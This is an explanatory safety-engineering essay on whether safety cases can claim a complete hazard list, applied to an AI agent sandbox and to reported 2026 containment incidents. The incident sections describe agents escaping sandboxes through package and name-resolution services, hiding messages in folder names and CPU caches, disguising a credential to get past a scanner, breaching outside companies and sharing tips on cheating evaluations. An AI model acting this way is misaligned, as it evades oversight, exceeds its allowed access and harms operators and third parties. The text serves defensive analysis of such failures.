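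Cohen's ranks can't be added or averaged, and they can be used to compare only similar hypotheses that have faced the same ordered tests. Graydon objects that Goodenough and colleagues turned the ranks into counts, which weight every doubt equally. He reprints one of their examples, in which a test of 4,603 demands is split into two doubts, one about the first 4,100 demands and one about the other 503. If each doubt counts once, removing either gives a score of 1|2, although one takes about eight times as much testing as the other. An operator could also raise a score from 4|6 to 14|16 by inventing ten trivial doubts and dismissing them.

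Goodenough and colleagues partly accept this. In earlier work, which Graydon quotes, they showed that the same claim and evidence could score 1|2 or 3|4 depending on how the analyst divided the doubts. They advise concentrating on the doubts that remain, and one remains under either score. A reviewer should do the same and ignore the ratio. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) adds that the method doesn't define how much confidence should rise when a doubt is eliminated.

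### The list of doubts may be incomplete too

The obvious objection is that the operator has replaced one incomplete list with another, because the people who forgot the shared disk can also fail to question whether the machine has one.

Goodenough and colleagues concede that doubts could continue forever. In practice, they say, people stop when further doubts no longer seem credible, and their method makes that decision visible. But the decision still depends on what those same people find credible.

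Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to writing safety cases and similar arguments, requires a case to be indefeasible (*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, 2022). This means that the developers have examined and answered reasonable doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Developers and evaluators both stop when the case meets this standard.

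The approach also makes the question of completeness hard to avoid. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with a newly installed light. In the example case, the light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and a separate claim is that these are the only things to consider. A sceptic then attaches a defeater to that claim, because a bulb that works today may soon wear out.

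Until someone investigates, the separate claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. A reviewer of the sandbox could therefore hold up the whole case by writing "I think the model leaves something out", even without knowing what. The operator then has three options:

- refute the doubt with evidence
- accept that it is right and change the case, and perhaps the sandbox
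- record it as a residual risk, with reasons why its likelihood and consequences are tolerable

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults, where a third might still occur. They accept that some such doubts will remain, but insist that someone make and record a conscious decision about them. They also recommend that the evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement" setting out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision on whether to deploy the system.

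Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest a calculation for deciding where to direct effort. Doubt is one minus confidence, and the doubt in a claim is the sum of the doubts in the claims beneath it. Suppose the operator has a doubt of 0.01 about each of the derivation, the search and the test, and 0.10 about whether the model leaves anything out. The total is 0.13, so confidence is 87%. Cutting the first three doubts tenfold raises confidence only to 89.7%, whereas halving the doubt about the model raises it to 92%. The 0.10 is a guess, but the operator can use even a rough guess to see where more work would help.

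None of this proves that the list of doubts is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues say that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect", and they compare a defeater, or doubt, in an argument to a hazard in a system. The search for doubts therefore needs varied methods, outside people and a stopping rule, just as the search for hazards does. Bloomfield and colleagues left systematic methods of finding defeaters to a separate report.

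Their reply works better as an account of how to make a decision. Somebody has to decide whether to use the sandbox, and a recorded doubt is easier to revisit than an unrecorded one. Their reply still leaves a lot to judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. The case included a defeater against the evidence meant to show that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. For the exercise, the authors assumed that the remaining doubt was minor because it concerned how quickly monitoring detects attacks rather than whether it does. They concluded that practitioners have to choose their own thresholds for such decisions.

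### Unknown hazards on the road

Developers of automated vehicles face the same problem on public roads, and two standards address it directly. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although no component has failed, such as a camera that works as designed but mistakes a lorry for the sky. It divides driving scenarios into four areas, which also fit the sandbox:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
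|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The agent downloads a listed library | The agent uploads an altered library |
| **Unknown** | A harmless request that nobody has thought of | A route through a disk that nobody drew |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They shrink the known one by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle may drive, and the unknown one by searching for new scenarios. Each scenario they find moves into a known area, where they can deal with it. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

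The diagram is useful because improving the controls on known hazards does not reduce the number of unknown ones. But the diagram doesn't show how large the unknown hazardous area is, so a developer still needs evidence like the estimates and test results in the strong claim.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, puts more weight on what happens after release. It requires manufacturers to have a safety case and keep checking it against experience in the field. They define measurements that would show a claim in the case to be false, and use the results to revise the design and the case. They must also look for surprises, because an unexpected event is evidence about what the analysis missed, even if nobody gets hurt.

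The operator of the sandbox can do the same with little effort. The strong claim predicts that about 1% of tasks will need unlisted access, so the operator can count the tasks that do. If the share rises to 3%, the operator learns from refused connections, rather than from an accident, that the estimate is wrong. But counting refusals won't reveal a route that bypasses default deny, so the operator also has to investigate anything odd that people notice by chance.

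### After a surprise

Suppose an engineer notices, two months after sign-off, that the nightly backup, which the operator installed to limit harm, copies the agent's working folder to a storage host outside the company. That host is not on the permission list. The firewall rules don't block the copy because they cover only the agent's traffic, and the backup program runs under its own account.

Hawkins notes that the operator may have to restrict or halt the system while assessing a new challenge to its safety case. Here, the operator can either pause the agent or stop the backup and accept that a mistake could now destroy more than ten hours' work.

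After a surprise, the operator writes down what happened, which part of the completeness claim it contradicts, and who noticed it and how. Who noticed it and how is important because the monitoring would not have revealed this route. The operator should write this record before repairing anything, while the original configuration is still there to examine.

**Finding the step that failed.** The harm was within scope, and the model was adequate because the machine's record included the backup's account and its network connection. The derivation failed because the shared resource matrix listed what the agent and the three services could do, but not what the machine's other programs could do. *R034*, an entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, gives six causes of missing hazards: incomplete system-level analysis, poor coordination between disciplines, poor documentation, weak safety processes,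 lack of time or money, and lack of expertise. In this case, the analysts may never have spoken to the people who run the backups.

**The failed step defines the class of omissions to search for.** The matrix left out every program on the machine that can read the agent's files and has its own network access. That might include a virus scanner that sends suspicious files to its manufacturer, or a crash reporter that attaches recent documents. If the operator defines the class as "backups", the search will probably find only backups.

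After a surprise, the operator should check whether the earlier estimates still hold, since a surprise may or may not contradict them. If an estimated 1% of tasks need unlisted access, the operator should expect about five such tasks in the next 500. Twelve would be hard to attribute to chance, because the probability of twelve or more is only about 0.5% if the estimate is right and the tasks are independent.

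The backup is a different kind of surprise because the 1% estimate came from the agent's own requests, which could never have included it. The estimate may still be right about requests, but it provides no evidence about other programs. The backup undermines the test result more seriously, because if it was running during the 4,603 tasks, the agent's data repeatedly reached an unapproved host while the operator counted the tasks as clean. The operator has to withdraw the claimed failure rate and run a new test that monitors every program on the machine.

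The most common error is probably to add the backup to the hazard log and stop there. This closes the incident quickly and makes the log look more complete, but it leaves the faulty step unchanged, so the next hazard of the same class will also be a surprise. Adding the storage host to the permission list as a fix would be even worse, because default deny allows the agent to contact any listed host directly.

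In Hawkins's insulin pump example, reports from other pumps reveal that some patients have an allergic reaction to the materials, a hazard missing from the log. Hawkins adds the hazard to the log and a claim about it to the risk argument. His method also requires working out what else a challenge affects, but the example leaves the five claims about the identification process unchanged, even though that process missed a hazard already known from similar devices. Searching for the whole class of missed hazards might have included checking how else the materials could harm a patient and what else the records of other pumps contain. The US precursor programme learned more from each event by working out what else could have followed from it.

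### Changes that void the claim

A claim can also lapse without a surprise. ASEMS requires new hazard analysis after any significant change in how people use a system, and Hawkins gives longer operating hours as an example of a change that a safety case may not have anticipated. The author should list such changes in the claim itself, along with the work that each would require:

| Change | What it voids | What the operator must redo |
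|---|---|---|
| A new component, such as a fourth service | The model and the derivation | The matrix entries and flows that involve it |
| New users | The demand profile behind the estimate and the test | The sample of tasks and the failure-free test |
| A new kind of work, such as database moves | The scope, the estimate and the test | The hazard analysis for that work, then the sample and the test |
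| A new version of the agent's language model | The record of what the agent does | The sample and the test |
| A supplier changes one of the services | The model of that service | The check on what the service can reach |
| A backup or account restriction goes | The limit on harm | The estimate of the worst loss |

The operator may not hear about some of these changes. A supplier can update the package server, and users can gradually give the agent different work. The claim therefore needs an expiry date, so that somebody compares the model with the machine and the sample with current tasks even if nothing seems to have changed.

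### Questions for the author

A reviewer doesn't have to repeat the analysis to test a completeness claim. These questions should expose most weak ones:

1. Which harms, which configuration and which kinds of work does the claim cover?
2. Where did the list of parts come from, and who compared it with the real system?
3. What did the team consider and dismiss, and why?
4. Who searched, and what did the last new person or method find?
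5. How much do you think is missing, and which hazards could never have appeared in the data behind that estimate?
6. When did you write the stopping rule, and has anyone changed it since?
7. What is the worst that an unlisted hazard could do, and could the control that limits the damage create a hazard of its own?
8. Which doubts remain, and who agreed to accept each of them?
9. What would show that the claim is wrong, and who would notice?
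10. After the last surprise, what else did you find when you searched for others like it?

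## What happened to containment lists for AI agents in 2026

The permission list in the sandbox example has three services: a package server, name resolution and logging. OpenAI ran similar research sandboxes in 2026. Its agents reached the internet through a package service in May and July, and through name resolution in September. In October, OpenAI reported that its own tests had found weaknesses in almost all of a group of services that included logging.

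Most of this record comes from the companies that ran the agents. OpenAI wrote the main accounts of its own incidents and chose what to include, so readers need to know which parts anyone else has confirmed.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack. The sandbox blocked outside sites. But the task came from a public benchmark whose instructions are to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its result publicly.

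The list itself was right, because the sandbox was supposed to block access to GitHub. Earlier models had stopped trying the GitHub step when the sandbox blocked them. Evaluations designed for shorter tasks didn't show what a more persistent model would do with an extra hour.

In a second failure, an automatic scanner that checked individual actions blocked one because it contained a credential. The model disguised the credential until the scanner no longer recognised it, and wrote that it was doing so to get round the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long task can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

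OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to keep following its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran. The rating may be right if nothing important was running there, but the US precursor programme would have assessed what the command could have done.

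New evaluations built from past failures are also a list built by discovery, and OpenAI accepts that no fixed set can anticipate every behaviour. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. On the day it published this, its staff found evidence that other models had broken into another company's systems during evaluations run without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

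### The package service that failed twice

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report OpenAI published the same day explain what the sandboxes allowed. Many agents had no direct internet connection but could download software from Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Some could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

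An internal package service is a sensible precaution, since the sandboxes then don't have to contact public servers. But this one needed internet access to fetch packages, and agents could write to it as well as read from it. The list was therefore safe only if the service did nothing except deliver software, and if agents in separate sandboxes couldn't use it to communicate. Neither assumption held:

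| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the package service | Its report mentions no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | After an alert the next day, on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
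| 4 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, blocked the known flaw, withdrew the shared credential and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again through the rebuilt service, and set up a new message board | Had already resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Used exposed credentials and unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems | Detected suspicious activity on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July |

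The agents were trying to solve a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. They went to Hugging Face to look for the answers.

The repair in early July is the most useful part for anyone who maintains a list. The responders closed the flaw they had found and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Within days, the agents had found a different flaw in the same service. The agents also stopped keeping notes in files and put messages in folder names instead. The class of functions to consider included every one that let the service contact the outside or let one agent leave something for another to read. Kemmerer's shared resource matrix would have had a row for folder names, showing that one agent can change them and another can read them.

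The responders lacked information that would have helped them search for that class. A team had seen the message board in late May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July failure were unaware of the board and its significance. They therefore treated the incident only as a compromised service, although the isolation between agents had also failed.

The mix of tasks given to the agents also mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An operator who had tested the sandbox only with tasks the agents could finish would have learned very little about this risk.

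OpenAI says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company already knew about the incident when it improved the monitoring, so this doesn't show how well the monitoring would work on an unfamiliar kind of failure.

OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment. Immediately after the incident, it paused its most advanced models in research clusters where they could run code. It then began restricting outbound traffic, including traffic routed indirectly through shared services, to approved destinations. It also began putting high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation.

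Removing one service doesn't remove every place where agents can leave messages. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also turned an outside wiki into a message board, where they shared tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI called this similar to incidents it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing them. OpenAI didn't say in its statement when it learned of the wiki, so the public record for 2026 may have other gaps.

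### The written boundary and the enforced one

On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a different kind of failure, in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The configuration did not enforce the written boundary, which confined the agents to a test.

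A similar case involved OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI (2026), the security testing company Irregular told models that they had no internet access and asked them to find hidden information in a simulated environment, but a configuration error had left the environment connected to the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model attacked the real website, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. The model didn't need a sophisticated escape to reach the site. Irregular paused the evaluations, added safeguards, and told OpenAI of related incidents with other companies' models in the same environment.

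An operator can easily check for this error by trying to reach an unlisted host from inside the sandbox before each run. A careful hazard analysis of the written list would not find the error, because the list was correct.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had nearly the reverse problem. On 25 July it began an evaluation in which agents had to break into three connected simulated environments. It deliberately gave them live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. The institute said this omission may have contributed to what followed.

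It found 19 events outside the intended scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside providers and made a server from its test environment reachable from the internet. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour.

In a count of 122 runs, 10 (8.2%) had unsanctioned actions. OpenAI's account does not include these numbers. The exact 95% interval is 4.0% to 14.6%. If the true rate were 4.0%, there would be 10 or more such runs only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 14.6%, there would be 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The rate is based on runs rather than the 19 events because several events can come from the same run, so dividing 19 by 122 (about 16%) would overstate the chance that a run goes wrong.

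The interval assumes that the runs were independent and equally likely to go wrong. Their chances probably differed, since they used models from two companies. They also weren't independent, because in one run GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that the other company's agent had left in public during another run. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval. The rate applies only to agents with open internet access and with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off.

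After these two cases, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, credentials and stop conditions with outside testers.

### Name resolution on 20 September

By September OpenAI had replaced live internet access with a stored copy of the web when training its most advanced models, according to a company statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Agents could search the copy and practise browsing without touching real websites. The environment still had a name-resolution service.

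On 20 September, an agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. The search tool returned nothing useful, and the agent could not reach search engines directly. It then found that the name-resolution service still passed queries to the outside, and used it to question a public chatbot. It sent at least 20 questions, according to *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*, a report on the Israeli news site Srugim.

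OpenAI's safety case for this work assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). The first assumption was false. The second held up well, since monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person soon began to review it. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). If somebody also has to stop the agent, a safety case needs more than an assumption about detection.

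OpenAI limited name lookups to approved domains and record types, which are the kinds of information a lookup can return. It also added blocks at two independent layers, and Srugim reports that each was meant to be enough on its own. This would be an improvement if the layers don't share a cause of failure, such as a single configuration file. The company also abandoned training that model and paused all other tool-using work with its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and searched for further weaknesses.

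### OpenAI's search for further routes

OpenAI described the results of that search on 23 October. It had assembled teams of agents, running on its models with the strongest cyber skills, to attack its own research environments. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, their objectives were to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries, and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

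Diario TI adds that the testing agents worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure and received its code and configuration details. This is a sensible approach because an agent in training would normally have to discover those details, so testing agents that start with them are more likely to find a weakness in the same time.

The scale is harder to judge. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes a "vast amount of computing power", but neither that report nor OpenAI's statement gives the number of agents, hours or attempts. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell how much evidence a failure to find something provides.

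After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed some of the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept others for metrics, logging and authentication. The company said that its testing agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI had chosen to keep these connections, so it had hardly forgotten them.

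The agents also escaped from virtual machines and found a way for isolated agents to exchange messages through a shared processor. They discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it affected security, but had not released a new version. An operator who checked the installed software against public lists of known vulnerabilities would therefore have found nothing wrong.

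OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. It said it had repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also said the search had turned up no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

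This claim allows for a route that is difficult to exploit, and for an easy one that the monitors would notice. An easy route is tolerable only if someone or something stops the agent in time, and on 20 September stopping it took over two hours. The decision to resume therefore depended on the new shutdown system as well as on the search. Whether a search like this is a valid stopping rule is a separate question.

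OpenAI has made this kind of testing part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company will keep live internet access out of frontier training until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

### What outsiders have checked

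Outside confirmation is strongest for the attack on Hugging Face. The company detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it before OpenAI knew of its involvement. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI later found among the agents' files, and its investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package service. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in its software and test the fixes. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged as an adviser, helped validate the main findings. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, published their own report on how the models had behaved.

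METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

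The review assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it can't confirm the September network repairs, the October findings or the shutdown system that OpenAI relied on when it resumed training. The evidence for those is still mostly OpenAI's own account, although the Brotli flaw now has a public record. The company's readiness to publish embarrassing findings counts in its favour, but outsiders can't tell from this what the search missed.

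The record was still growing in the autumn, by which time OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's October post, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI kept its policy of training without live internet access and said that it continuously has its strongest models attack the system. It also said the Hugging Face incident showed why nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own training and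 the controls around it.

### Four kinds of failure

These cases fall into four groups, which need different repairs:

| Failure | Cases | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry: nobody wrote a rule for something the agent could do | Use of the open internet in the UK institute's runs; messages through a shared processor | Write the rule or close the route |
| Permitted entry with unexamined behaviour: a listed service can do more than the operator realised | The package service; name resolution; services for metrics, logging and authentication | Examine what each service can reach, store and pass on |
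| Harmful combination: permissions or steps that look acceptable separately cause harm together | Notes that one agent could write and another could read; the disguised credential | Check permissions across agents and actions across the whole task |
| List not enforced: the rule is right, but the system does not apply it | The Anthropic and Irregular evaluations; the GitHub upload; escapes from virtual machines | Test from inside the sandbox that it refuses what it should |

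Some cases could fit more than one row. OpenAI described the September incident as a gap in its network restrictions, while press reports call it either a configuration error or a weakness in filtering. If a rule on name lookups existed and the filter failed to apply it, the list was not enforced. If no such rule existed, nobody had examined what the lookup service would carry. The repair covered both possibilities by adding a rule about approved lookups and two places to enforce it.

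The table contains only failures that somebody noticed and a company or testing body disclosed, so the number of cases in each row doesn't show how common each failure is. Harmful combinations are probably under-represented because a reviewer who looks at one step or one agent at a time may see nothing wrong, whereas a connection to an unapproved host is fairly easy to recognise afterwards.

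## Whether coverage arguments hold for AI agents

The operator's safety case uses 1,000 recorded tasks to estimate what is missing and 4,603 clean tasks to bound the failure rate. These figures apply to next month's work only if the set of hazards and the demand profile stay the same, the runs are independent, and nothing is looking for the failures. Engineers hardly need to state the last assumption for a valve, which can't search for ways to fail.

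An AI agent can break all four assumptions:

| Assumption | A new model replaces the old one | Agents share what they find | An agent searches for a way to finish its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The set of hazards is fixed | A weakness that no earlier model could use becomes a hazard | Agents turn ordinary storage into a message board | The agent combines harmless steps into a new route |
| The demand profile is stable | The same tasks lead to different requests | One agent's find changes what the others try | Tasks that the agent can't finish produce most of the unusual requests |
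| Runs are independent | Every run has the new model's habits in common | One find can cause hundreds of failures | Each refusal tells the agent what to try next |
| Nothing seeks the failures | The new model may persist where the old one gave up | Agents can divide the search between them | The failure rate depends on the agent's skill |

A hazard log can become incomplete even if the sandbox doesn't change, because the foreseeable conditions that make a state hazardous include what the agent can do. Engadget reports that in OpenAI's autumn tests, isolated agents communicated by manipulating data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. An analyst who left the cache off a log written for much weaker models may have been right to do so at the time.

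The demand profile can also change when the tasks stay the same, because the agent, not the operator, chooses which requests to make while working on them. An operator who replaces an older model with a persistent one, like the long-horizon model that OpenAI described, may need a new record of requests even for the same tasks.

Independence fails most clearly when agents can leave each other messages. Suppose 100 agents work on separate tasks and each has a 1% chance of finding a way to escape. If they search independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the average number of escapes is one. If the first to escape tells the others how and they all follow, the chance of at least one escape is still about 63%, but the average number of escapes rises to about 63. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*,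 notes that if an operator knows only that the agents influence each other, the chance of at least one escape could be as low as one agent's chance or as high as the sum of all their chances. In this example, the range is 1% to 100%.

Sharing also distorts the estimate of what is missing. The operator's 3% came from six kinds of request that each occurred once among 200 requests. If agents pass on four of those and other agents repeat them, only two kinds still count as seen once. The estimate then falls to about 1%, even though the unseen kinds are as likely to turn up as before.

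Safety engineers ordinarily assume that nothing is seeking out the failures. Long (2026), a doctoral student among safety engineers at the University of York, explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that they usually argue for safety under stated environmental conditions and in intended use, and leave out adversarial use. An agent that looks for a way round its sandbox doesn't fit this division between intended and adversarial use, because it may do what an intruder would do even when the operator is using it as intended on an ordinary task.

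### A clean record and a new model

Suppose the sandbox has an unlisted route that the current model meets by chance once in 100,000 runs. In 1,000 runs, the operator can expect

1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01 hits

A new model then replaces it. This one searches for ways round obstacles and finds the route in 5% of its runs:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50 hits

The sandbox is unchanged, and the earlier test was sound. The old model had better than a 95% chance of completing 4,603 tasks without meeting the route, and its true failure rate was far below the one in 1,000 that the operator claimed. But that rate described the old model in the sandbox, so the clean record no longer bounds the risk with a new model. The operator can't fix this with a correction factor, because the old model didn't search, and its record therefore gives no information about how well another model will search.

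Bishop and Bloomfield's bound also fails. After 1,000 runs, it limits a single fault to about 0.00037 failures per run, but with the new model the fault causes failures at about 136 times that rate. The fault went undetected because the old model almost never triggered it.

Still, an operator who repeats even a short test after every change of model would probably detect a difference this large. If the new model finds the route in 5% of runs, the chance that it completes 90 runs without finding it is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%.

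The choice of tasks can matter more than their number, though. Suppose the new model searches only when it can't finish a task by permitted means, which happens on one task in 100, and then finds the route 5% of the time, or on one task in 2,000 overall. A test of 4,603 ordinary tasks would miss the route about one time in ten. A test of 90 tasks that the model can't finish by permitted means would miss it about one time in 100.

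Real incidents suggest that operators should include such tasks. Bouke collected 22 reports of agents acting outside their approved scope. In six of them, the agent could not have completed its task within that scope, and in nine more the report didn't make clear whether it could.

### Attempts and effects

A count of escapes doesn't show whether the agent rarely tried to escape or tried constantly but was usually blocked. To separate these cases, Bouke's paper treats a run as a series of attempts, each of which can end the run in one of three ways: the agent completes the task as approved, stops safely (by declaring the task infeasible or asking a person), or escapes its scope. Otherwise the run continues, perhaps after the boundary has blocked something. Statisticians call these competing hazards because whichever ending comes first rules out the others. "Hazard" here has its statistical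 meaning, the probability that an event happens at a given attempt if the run has not already ended.

The probability of an escape at each attempt is then

e = a × b

where a is the probability that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the probability that such an attempt takes effect. Suppose one agent goes out of scope on 2% of attempts, and its boundary lets half of them through. Another does so on 50% of attempts, and its boundary lets 2% through. Both escape on 1% of attempts. But if a new flaw raises b to one half for the second agent, its rate jumps to 25%. An operator who had recorded only escapes would have thought the two systems equally safe.

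Bouke warns that *a* depends on the boundary as well as the agent, because what an agent tries depends on what the environment has already refused. Likewise, *b* depends on the agent as well as the boundary, because how often attempts succeed depends on which ones the agent chooses.

The model also shows how much depends on whether the agent gives up. Take a task that it can't finish within the rules, and let e be 0.001. If the agent never stops, its chance of escaping within K attempts is 1 − 0.999ᴷ, which is 1% after ten attempts and 63% after 1,000. If it also stops safely on 0.9% of attempts, its chance of ever escaping is

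0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.009) = 10%

however long it may run. To keep the chance at or below 5%, the operator could limit it to 68 attempts. These figures assume that the probabilities stay constant, so they will be too optimistic for an agent that learns from each refusal.

An agent can stop only if the system lets it. Bouke describes an incident in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration prevented the command from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A permission list should therefore include a working stop command, and omitting it doesn't fail safe. Bouke also cites a benchmark of contradictory programming tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag the task for a person. Cheating on a test differs from leaving a sandbox, but a way to report an impossible task takes little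 effort to add and seems worth having.

Few evaluations record enough to estimate a and b. Bouke examined 102 published between January 2025 and September 2026:

| What the evaluation does | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Records an out-of-scope effect or a breach of the task's specification | 87 |
| Treats safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Does both of these | 20 |
| Separates blocked attempts from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
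| Does so with a scored record | 11 |
| Releases step-by-step records, at least in part | 26 |
| Releases everything the full model needs | 0 |

Of the 26 evaluations with step-by-step records, only one allows a direct estimate of a and b at each attempt. Eight others would allow it if their records were relabelled. Two evaluations give both figures for whole runs. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the boundary failed in about half of the runs with an attempt. In the other, a model tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. The two models made attempts at similar rates, and most of the difference in their success rates came from what the environment allowed.

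The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because one person did the main extraction, using questions derived from the paper's own model. When a second reader checked a sample blind, the two agreed only 73% to 77% of the time on points such as whether an evaluation distinguishes blocked attempts. The finding that no evaluation qualified is more reliable, because Bouke still found none after resolving every doubtful answer in the evaluation's favour.

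The environment let an out-of-scope action take effect in 20 of the 22 incidents. But an escape is much more likely to produce a public report than a blocked attempt is, so the figure doesn't show how often boundaries fail.

The sandbox operator can start tracking blocked attempts today, because the firewall already logs them. If they rise from 1 to 40 per 100 tasks after a model update, the operator learns of the change in the agent's behavior before anything gets out of the sandbox.

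### What carries over

Some coverage arguments don't depend on the agent's habits, so they still hold when the model changes. The best example is an argument about a small, closed interface. Suppose the operator replaces the three services with one program that accepts only three commands: fetch one of 40 approved libraries, submit the finished code, or stop. There are then 42 possible requests, ignoring differences in the submitted code, and an analyst can check what each one does regardless of which model sends it. The submitted code could contain anything, so the operator has to treat it as untrusted.

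Even this list covers only single requests. Twenty downloads, each chosen from 40 libraries, can encode about 106 bits, enough for a short message if another agent can read the download log. The analyst therefore has to include the log in the shared resource matrix. An analyst can finish the matrix for a program this small but may never finish one for a full package server.

A rule that denies an action also works when no one has predicted why an agent would attempt it. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that agents can carry out sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and that something will eventually lure them into acting maliciously. One of its rules stops an agent from sending anything outside after it has read a sensitive file. The system can enforce this rule without distinguishing a careless upload from a theft or trusting the agent's explanation.

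For the parts that nobody can enumerate, an operator can test with searchers stronger than the model in the sandbox. Suppose testing agents receive the source code, extra time and more computing power, and none gets out in 459 runs. By the failure-free rule, their success rate is below 1%, with 99% confidence. If the contained model is no better at finding routes than they are, the bound applies to it too. This is much better evidence than a clean record from ordinary work, because the agents were searching for a way out. But it depends on the assumption that the model is no better at searching, just as Böhme's fuzzing results cover only attackers no better equipped than the tester.

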